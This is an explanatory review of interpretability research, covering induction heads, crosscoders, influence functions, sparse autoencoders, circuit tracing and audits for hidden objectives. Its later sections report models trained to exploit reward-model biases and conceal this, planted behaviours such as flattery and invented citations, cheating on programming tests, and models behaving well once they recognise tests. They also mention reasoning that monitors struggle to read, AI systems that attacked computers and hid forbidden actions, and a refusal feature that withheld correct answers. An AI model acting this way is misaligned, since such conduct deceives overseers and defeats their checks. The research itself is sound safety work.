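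Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They wanted to know how much each model benefited from the text it had already read, which they called in-context learning, and measured it like this:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

An average score of −0.4 over many texts means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In models with more than one layer, the score's magnitude was below 0.15 until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed only a small bump.

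After the transition, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* once the name had already appeared in the passage. But they were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" every time until then.

Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues ran two further tests. They altered the transformer so that each head received a blend of the current and previous tokens, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models, which otherwise barely use context, learned to use it, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared in those built only from attention heads.

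They did not run the removal test on their large models, and for some of those they had only 15 checkpoints. Induction heads probably matter in large models too, but it's uncertain whether they account for most of the in-context learning. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that some induction heads turn into a different type of head later in training, and that this type becomes more important for learning from examples in a prompt.

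The change may also be less abrupt than it looks. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and only their combined effect was sudden. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length.

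### Following internal features across checkpoints

Researchers studying grokking and induction heads knew which mechanism to look for. Newer methods follow thousands of *internal features*, patterns in a network's activity that represent something, such as a plural noun. Researchers usually extract these from a finished model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. But if they fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, they can't easily tell whether pattern 812 in one dictionary is the same as pattern 67 in the next.

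A *crosscoder* avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once:

f(x) = σ( Σ E꜀ a꜀(x) + b )

â꜀(x) = D꜀ f(x) + d꜀

In these formulas, a꜀(x) is the activity at checkpoint c when the model processes token x, and the sum runs over the checkpoints. The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero, and the remaining entries show which features are active. All checkpoints share f(x), but each has its own D꜀, which converts f(x) into an estimate â꜀(x) of the original activity. Fitting adjusts E, D, b and d so that the estimates are accurate and use few features. Column i of D꜀ is the pattern for feature i at checkpoint c. If the column's length is close to zero, the feature does not exist at that checkpoint.

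*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of two open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present at random initialization and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000.

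That is much later than Olsson and colleagues' induction heads, which formed within 5 billion tokens, or about 2,500 Pythia steps. The two studies may be measuring different things, since one induction head can copy any repeated token, while a feature may respond only to particular tokens. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

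Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when features start to affect a model's answers. They studied three models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM), fitting crosscoders of 16,384 features to the models' activity on 400 million tokens. Their test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after a plural subject. For each feature i and checkpoint c, they estimated the *indirect effect*, IE, which is how far the model would shift towards the wrong verb if they switched the feature off. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

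RelIE(i, c) = |IE(i, c)| / Σ |IE(i, c′)|, summing over all the checkpoints c′

The following shares are for three of Pythia's features.

| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

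Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and then stayed stable. Yet the features behind its answers kept changing, from detectors of particular word pieces to detectors of more general grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features specific to one language gradually merged into shared ones, though much less for Hindi and Arabic than for languages in the Latin script. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which is partly subjective, and they found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret.

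A model's answers can also be a poor guide to when it acquired an ability, because the model has to learn how to turn its internal activity into answers. Its last step is the *readout*, a table of learned parameters that converts this activity into a score for each possible token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that by training step 512, Pythia-6.9B's internal activity almost perfectly revealed whether a subject was singular or plural, but its choice of verb was still no better than chance.

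He et al. adapted the crosscoder to track the readout itself. Their version needs only the saved parameters, whereas Ge et al. had to run their models on 800 million tokens. In Pythia, the readout reorganised 0.4–1.1% of the way through training, close to when induction heads form in large models. Some abilities that seem to appear at that point may therefore have formed earlier. In models with 31 million parameters, training the readout faster closed the gap sooner and barely affected the final loss. He et al. trained each of these models only once, and the effect in larger models is still unknown.

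### Marking stages of development

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, hopes that studying how mechanisms form will let developers prevent dangerous abilities instead of diagnosing them afterwards. For that, developers would need a sign that something new is forming before they know what it is. One candidate is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how precisely the data determine the current parameters. Take all nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the current loss, and call their volume V(ε). As ε gets smaller,

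V(ε) ≈ C × ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. (Some models need an additional logarithmic factor.) For a single parameter with loss w², the settings within ε run from −√ε to √ε. Their volume is 2 × ε^½, so λ is ½. With the flatter loss w⁴, the volume is 2 × ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Roughly speaking, a higher λ means that the network's current solution is more complex.

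For a real network, researchers estimate λ by making many small random changes to the parameters and recording how much the loss rises. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that the trend in this estimate changes at recognisable points in the training of small transformers. They divided the training of one 3-million-parameter model into five stages, and the induction circuit formed during the third and fourth. Barez and colleagues describe a refined version of the measure that covers one attention head at a time. Researchers can use it to sort heads into types without defining the types first, but so far they have tried it only on toy models. They have matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and have not yet used λ to predict one.

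*Susceptibilities* show which parts of a network affect which predictions. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, calculated them for the same 3-million-parameter model. In simplified notation, the susceptibility of head C for token y after text x is

χ = −Cov( ΔL꜀ , ℓ(x, y) − L )

The covariance, Cov, is taken over small random changes to the parameters, with harmful changes less likely. ΔL꜀ is how much a change to head C raises the overall loss, and ℓ(x, y) − L is how much worse the model does on this token than on average. Suppose three changes raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss on this token exceeds the average by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. A negative value suggests the head helps predict the token, because damaging the head hurts this prediction more than most. A positive value suggests the head makes the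 token harder to predict.

The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 numbers. Wang and colleagues plotted these on a two-dimensional map at four points in training. At step 900 the map showed little order, but by the end it had separate regions for word endings, digits and repeated sequences. Spaces and line breaks had also split off into a "spacing fin", which led the researchers to discover a mechanism for counting spaces. Three other models, trained from different random starts, developed in much the same way.

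This comes closer to discovery than the saliency maps did, since nobody was looking for a spacing mechanism. But 95% of the variation at the end of training lay along a single axis, which mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole favoured or opposed a token. Finer differences between heads are a small part of the signal. The model is also tiny, with two layers and only attention heads to process the tokens.

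### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A developer could find out how one past borrower affected the loan rule by deleting that borrower's record and training again. This gives the right answer but requires a full training run for every borrower. An *influence function* estimates the effect from the finished model.

It starts by giving example m a little extra weight, ε, in the loss:

L(w) + ε × ℓ(z_m, w)

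Training on this new loss would end at slightly different parameters, w_ε. The slope of the new loss is zero there:

∇L(w_ε) + ε × ∇ℓ(z_m, w_ε) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dw/dε + ∇ℓ(z_m, w*) = 0, and therefore dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, w*)

Here w* are the original trained parameters, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around them. The effect on any quantity M that depends on the parameters, such as one applicant's score, is

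influence of m on M = −∇M(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, w*)

In the original loss, each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Suppose a model estimates a single number, w, from the data 2, 4 and 12. With the error ½(w − z)² for each value z, the best estimate is the mean, 6. At that estimate, the slope of the error for the value 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, and H is 1, so dw/dε is 6. Deleting the 12 means setting ε to −⅓, which gives a predicted change of −2. The predicted new estimate is therefore 4, but the actual mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

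The prediction is off because the estimate follows a curve as ε changes, while the influence function follows the straight line that touches the curve at ε = 0. Deleting a third of the data is a large step along that line. For a mean, the true change is the deleted value's distance from the mean divided by n − 1, while the predicted change is that distance divided by n. With 1,000 past borrowers instead of three numbers, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small.

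Barez and colleagues report that the original method performs poorly on large networks. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it rarely does exactly, and that H has an inverse, which it often lacks. Researchers therefore ask instead how the parameters would change if the example counted a little more, while the parameters and the model's other predictions stayed close to their current values. The answer has the same form, but replaces H with a related table that always has an inverse.

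That table has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a billion parameters it would have 10¹⁸ entries. K-FAC approximates the table by treating each layer separately and building that layer's part from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to 2 million. An improved version, EK-FAC, has let researchers apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. ASTRA, a 2025 method, uses EK-FAC to get more accurate estimates with less manual tuning.

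In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates a few sentences about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text was a passage about a singer's career that contained translation, with alternating English and Chinese lines. It had nothing to do with dogs or frisbees, so a search for matching phrases would not have found it.

*TracIn*, a method from 2020, avoids H by using checkpoints:

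TracIn(z_m, z) = Σ ηₜ × ∇ℓ(z, wₜ) · ∇ℓ(z_m, wₜ)

The sum runs over saved checkpoints t, and ηₜ is the size of the training step. If the two slopes point the same way, a training step on example m also reduces the error on case z. Each checkpoint adds its own term, so a developer can see when the example mattered most. The score can miss what happened between checkpoints.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these methods but done less to establish their reliability. Because training again from a different random start gives different results, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) estimate how an example changes the range of models that training might produce. Matthew Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace concepts, represented by internal features, to the training examples that shaped them. But Barez and colleagues still list accumulating errors, variation between training runs and high memory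 use as obstacles for the largest models. They consider it unclear whether influence functions can reliably find the data responsible for an unwanted ability.

Even exact influence scores for single examples could mislead, because examples interact. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding one person's details to the training data made a model about 7.5 times as likely to memorise other people's details. A company that deletes the most influential records one by one may therefore get results that differ from those predicted by the individual scores.

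### Using explanations to change training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. A developer who checked only the code the model wrote would not have noticed it.

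To find the cause, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and picked out the features whose activity had risen most. One of these, named the "toxic persona" feature, was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. This suggests that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a character the model had already learned in earlier training. In one test, training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring the measured misalignment back to zero.

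*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the same year, start from a trait that somebody names in advance. For a trait such as sycophancy, a program writes instructions that encourage it and instructions that discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both, and the vector is the difference in its average internal activity:

v = (average activity when the model shows the trait) − (average activity when it does not)

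The researchers tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three traits: malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. They fine-tuned the models on various datasets and measured how far each model's activity moved along each trait's vector. This movement correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

Developers can use the vectors in two ways to influence training. Before fine-tuning, they can measure how strongly each training example points along a vector and remove the examples that score highest. During fine-tuning, they can add the vector to the model's activity, then stop adding it once training is over. If the model is already being pushed towards sycophancy, for example, training tends to adjust the parameters less in that direction. Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector during fine-tuning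 limited how much of the trait the models acquired.

Later work has also applied internal features to the training data. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) used sparse autoencoders to label individual tokens connected with an ability they wanted a model not to learn, used the labels to train a classifier that needs less compute, and filtered those tokens out. Filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and it worked better as the models got larger. Barez and colleagues report that another 2026 study found signals available before fine-tuning that predict how well aligned the resulting model will be. They know of no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when a measure leaves its permitted range, and checks the result.

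Filtering can also miss biases that aren't visible in the training data. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model acquired a hidden bias by training on another model's output, which consisted only of lists of numbers in which a person would have found nothing to remove.

Persona vectors also have the same weakness as tests for spurious attributes, because developers can monitor only the traits they have thought to name. OpenAI's comparison was more open-ended, since it ranked features by how much they had changed, and the researchers then worked out what the features meant. But the researchers had a reason to look because they already knew the model was misaligned.

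## Parameters: what the trained network computes

A persona vector can show a developer that a network has become more sycophantic, but not how the network produces a sycophantic answer. The parameters must contain that information, because little else affects the output apart from the input and some deliberate randomness. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use a trained network's parameters and internal activity to work out what steps it carries out. This takes about a minute for the loan rule, but a developer learns very little from reading a large network's parameters one at a time, and their number is only part of the reason.

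Parameters are hard to interpret individually because different parameters can describe the same calculation. For example, suppose the next layer multiplies by 2 the output of the unit that computes income − 20 × missed payments − 15, with negative totals set to zero. An engineer could multiply all the unit's parameters by 10, so that each missed payment subtracts 200 from the total, and have the next layer multiply by 0.2 instead. Every applicant would still get the same score, so the 20 can't be interpreted without the parameters that follow it.

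Whole units are often no easier to interpret. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs.

### Three features in two dimensions

A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Anthropic's interpretability team studied this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

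Suppose a lender's network has to pass three facts about an applicant through a layer of only two units: whether the applicant is self-employed, has recently moved, or is a student. It can give each fact a direction in the plane of the two units' outputs, with 120 degrees between any two directions:

- self-employed: (1, 0)
- recently moved: (−0.5, 0.87)
- student: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two outputs by the feature's corresponding coordinate and adding the results. It then replaces negative readings with zero.

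| True of the applicant | Outputs of the two units | Three readings | After zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Self-employed and recently moved | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If an applicant has one feature, the network recovers it exactly. Two features interfere with each other, so the network recovers each at half strength. Three cancel out, so the applicant looks the same as one with none of them.

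Storing three features in two units works better when the features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If each feature is true of 1% of applicants, independently of the others, two or more are true of only about 3 applicants in 10,000. A network that gave two of the features a unit each and dropped the third would miss the third for 100 applicants in 10,000. A network with thousands of units also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than units, so any two features interfere only slightly.

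The example also shows how a polysemantic unit arises. The first unit outputs −0.5 both for someone who has recently moved and for a student, so nobody could tell from its output which applied. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large networks, and Barez and colleagues list it as one.

### Removing parts and tracing circuits

The most direct way to find out what a part of a trained network does is to remove it and see what changes. Researchers set the part's output to zero, replace it with its average, or copy in the value it had on a different input.

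Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how strongly the model prefers "Mary" as the next word, and found three attention heads that copied the right name into the answer. But when they removed all three, the preference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously done little copied the name instead. So removing a part can change almost nothing even when that part matters a great deal.

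Removing a unit can also make it seem more important than it is. If a unit outputs about 50 for every applicant and the next layer's parameters allow for that, setting it to zero will shift everyone's score, even though the unit doesn't help tell applicants apart. Replacing the unit's output with its average instead of zero avoids this particular mistake.

A *circuit* is a set of parts, with the connections between them, that together perform a task. Wang and colleagues' circuit had 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detected that "John" appeared twice, others used this to steer attention away from "John", and others copied the remaining name. The circuit on its own kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Joseph Miller and colleagues (2024) later found that scores like this depend heavily on details such as how researchers remove everything outside the circuit, so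 the 87% partly reflects how it was measured.

In 2025 Anthropic's team applied a faster method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a substitute for parts of the network from more readable features, then graphed how those features affected each other on a single prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the total and another computing the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

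The team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute can also reach the right output through computations the original doesn't use, a problem the team explored in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Other post hoc explanations have the same weakness.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is why units are unreadable, an obvious remedy is to recover the directions that the features use. A sparse autoencoder takes the network's activity x, converts it into a longer list h, and rebuilds x from h. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

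h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activity x̂, and the second is λ times the sum of the entries of h. Each column of W_D has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature.

For an applicant who has recently moved, the activity was (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three true directions can rebuild this from a single entry of 1. A dictionary whose directions are left, right, up and down can also rebuild it exactly, but it needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", which add up to 1.37. The penalty is therefore lower for the true directions.

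The same penalty can also favour false directions. Suppose self-employed people move often. For a self-employed person who recently moved, the true directions need two values of 1, a total of 2. But the activity, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so a dictionary with an extra entry for "self-employed and recently moved" needs a total of only 1. Training may add that entry, and the "self-employed" entry then stays at zero for some self-employed people. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a real case, a feature for words beginning with S that failed to respond to the word "short".

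The penalty also makes entries too small. If the true value is 1, an entry of t gives a loss of (1 − t)² + λt, which is lowest at t = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the entry would be 0.9. Newer designs mostly fix this.

Sparse autoencoders have found some features that people easily recognise. In 2024 Anthropic's team fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the team amplified it enough, the model described itself as the bridge. But around 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a large sample of text. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) fitted dictionaries to a single network from different random starts, and only about 30% of the features matched. A dictionary is therefore one possible description of the network, and probably not a definitive list of the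 concepts it uses.

People also have to read the results, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. One experiment averaged the activity over a whole turn of conversation before fitting the dictionary. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged features were worse for identifying a given turn among ten (74% against 95%), but an AI judge usually rated them as a more complete description of the turn.

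### Splitting the parameters, or training them to be readable

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity, and the parameters that produce the activity stay as they were. In early 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting the parameters themselves. They look for simpler parts that add up to the original parameters, and they want any one input to need as few parts as possible. In the three-feature example, the parameters leading into the two units form this table:

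| | Self-employed | Recently moved | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

It splits into three tables, each with one filled column and zeros elsewhere. If a recent move is the only input that applies to someone, an engineer could delete the other two tables without changing that person's result.

The method recovered parts like these in small artificial networks, but it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. A version from later that year, *stochastic parameter decomposition*, predicts which parts the network doesn't need for a given input, removes random combinations of them, and adjusts the split until the output stays the same. It was more stable, but the tests again used toy networks whose correct split the researchers already knew, and nobody knows the correct split for a commercial model.

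Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks to be less tangled from the start. They forced nearly all the parameters to be zero, in the most extreme case about 999 in 1,000, so that each unit had only a few connections. One of their networks, trained on Python code, had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and it did this with a small circuit. An early layer marked where the opening quotation mark was and whether it was single or double, and a later attention head found that position and copied the type to the end. On their tasks, circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar loss.

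Sparse networks of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. Rudin's advice to build readable models from the start works well for tables of data about defendants, but no company would follow it for a leading language model if it required that much more computing power. The sparse networks are more useful for studying how larger networks work, if those turn out to use similar circuits.

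### Two tests of understanding

A plausible explanation of a circuit is easy to write, so it needs to be tested. Researchers can check whether it correctly predicts what the network will do on new inputs and how the network's behaviour will change when they alter the part it describes.

Researchers often apply the prediction test to the labels they give features. A language model reads examples that activate a feature, writes a label, and then predicts from the label alone which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. A high score shows that the label matches the feature's activity, but not that the feature affects the network's output.

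In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two features in a model that responded to the word "green" and looked nearly identical. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers then looked at which later features each one fed into. The second fed into features for the colour codes used in web design, so they predicted that suppressing it would change the answer when the prompt asked for the code for green. When they tested this, the model gave the code for blue instead.

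They also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features within ten groups of three to five lookalikes, where only one feature per group affected the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. With examples of what activates each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Information about the later features helped, but the best score was only 0.355.

An explanation of a model's behavior can pass a causal test without having been tested on new cases. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) describes 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a refusal feature that drew attention away from the correct answer, and suppressing that one feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is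 strong evidence that they found a real cause. But they measured the recovery on the same questions they had studied, so it is weaker evidence about other ways the model might withhold an answer.

The network that learned to add modulo 113 performed well when researchers intervened on it because they had a formula for the whole calculation. Accounts of language models each cover one behaviour, usually on one kind of prompt. Gao and colleagues came closer to a general account with a circuit for counting brackets. Their description implied that long texts would dilute the circuit's signal, and long texts did make the network fail.

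### Searching for a planted fault

These tests work only when there is already an explanation to check. A developer whose model has a hidden fault has to find an explanation first, and researchers have tried to measure how much access to the model's internals helps.

Later studies followed the design of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

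The three teams that had the parameters and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data for the invented study, so their success may not have come from interpretability. When other Anthropic researchers later gave the task to AI agents, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training text included the invented documents, and the agents failed otherwise. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search text.

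In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to disclose it. These combinations produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

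With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and it didn't use the internals at all. It had a second AI write many opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The five tools that did use internals had mixed results:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of tools that use internals |
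|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost no change |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success falls by 3.8 points |

A tool can make an investigator less effective by offering false leads. One tool shifted the model's activity toward honesty, but the model then often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the investigating agent spent its time on those. The agent also missed good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

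Tools that used a model's internals sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the document-trained version with the milder training, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by talking to the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder that pointed to features about governance. Two tools that used no internals led it to the answer in 15 of 16.

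The results depend on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. A more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. Faults that researchers plant through brief extra training may also be easier to find than faults that develop on their own. But the decline under stronger training is a bad sign, because developers would most want to use the internals when a model conceals its faults well.

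A newer tool did better on Anthropic's original puzzle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a piece of internal activity into a few short paragraphs of text. A second copy reconstructs the activity from that text, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction match the original closely. The text typically captures 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

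Agents using this tool could discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, even though the agents saw none of its training data. Sparse autoencoders fitted to the same general text did not reliably help. They found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting it to the other quirks.

These descriptions contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The training rewards text from which the second copy can rebuild the activity, and doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims tend to be on the right subject, and that claims that recur at several points in the text are more likely to be true. The descriptions also depend on the choice of layer. At a later layer, they mentioned individual biases but not the concept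 of a reward model. An investigator studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to try.

### How much of a network to explain

Results like these have intensified a dispute about the field's goals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic programmes to open the black box and understand all its pieces. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

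The best argument for understanding all the pieces of a network is that developers may need to show it contains no deceptive mechanism. A developer who finds one has learned something important, even with a crude method, but learns much less from finding none, because the mechanism may be in a part nobody examined or may become active only in situations nobody tried. A description that leaves out 20–40% of the activity cannot rule out such a mechanism. Supporters of the ambitious programme can also argue that looking for general principles produces ideas that a search for quick results would miss.

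Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to pursue this aim and was the lead author of the study of modular addition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced that they would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress by whether a method helped with those problems.

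In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity, and that he didn't learn much from it. The team learned more once they asked what the autoencoders were useful for. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they were worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name. One such method is the *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, fit to predict one chosen property.

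Nanda's favourite example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before its release, it showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector for test recognition, much like a persona vector, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The subtraction itself might cause some odd behaviour, so the 8% is not a clean measurement of how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. It is still more informative than 0%, and the researchers obtained it without reverse-engineering the model.

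Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and there were also practical reasons to hurry. Developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also needed to investigate why AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

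The change seems right given what each approach has delivered. Full accounts exist for toy networks and a few narrow tasks, while a simple subtraction repaired a safety test for a leading model. But the pragmatists have set aside the argument about proving a negative without answering it, and Nanda himself says that interpretability won't solve safety alone. If a regulator or a company's board demands assurance that a model contains no hidden aim, no current method could provide it.

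### What developers rely on now

Anthropic builds monitors for its production models on tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company also uses these tools to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the tools' descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. The descriptions supplied only a hypothesis, which the auditors then confirmed in the data.

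Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same tool to look for unspoken recognition of tests. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and checked whether any of the tool's descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of transcripts had such a mention, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said it was being evaluated. But in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool reported recognition less often than the model openly stated it. The researchers therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate the true rate of recognition.

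Other developers use simpler tools, such as the linear probes Google DeepMind has used to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. Researchers also keep refining methods for reading intermediate layers. For example, the "J++ lens" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) uses a single table of numbers per layer to convert activity into the concepts it represents.

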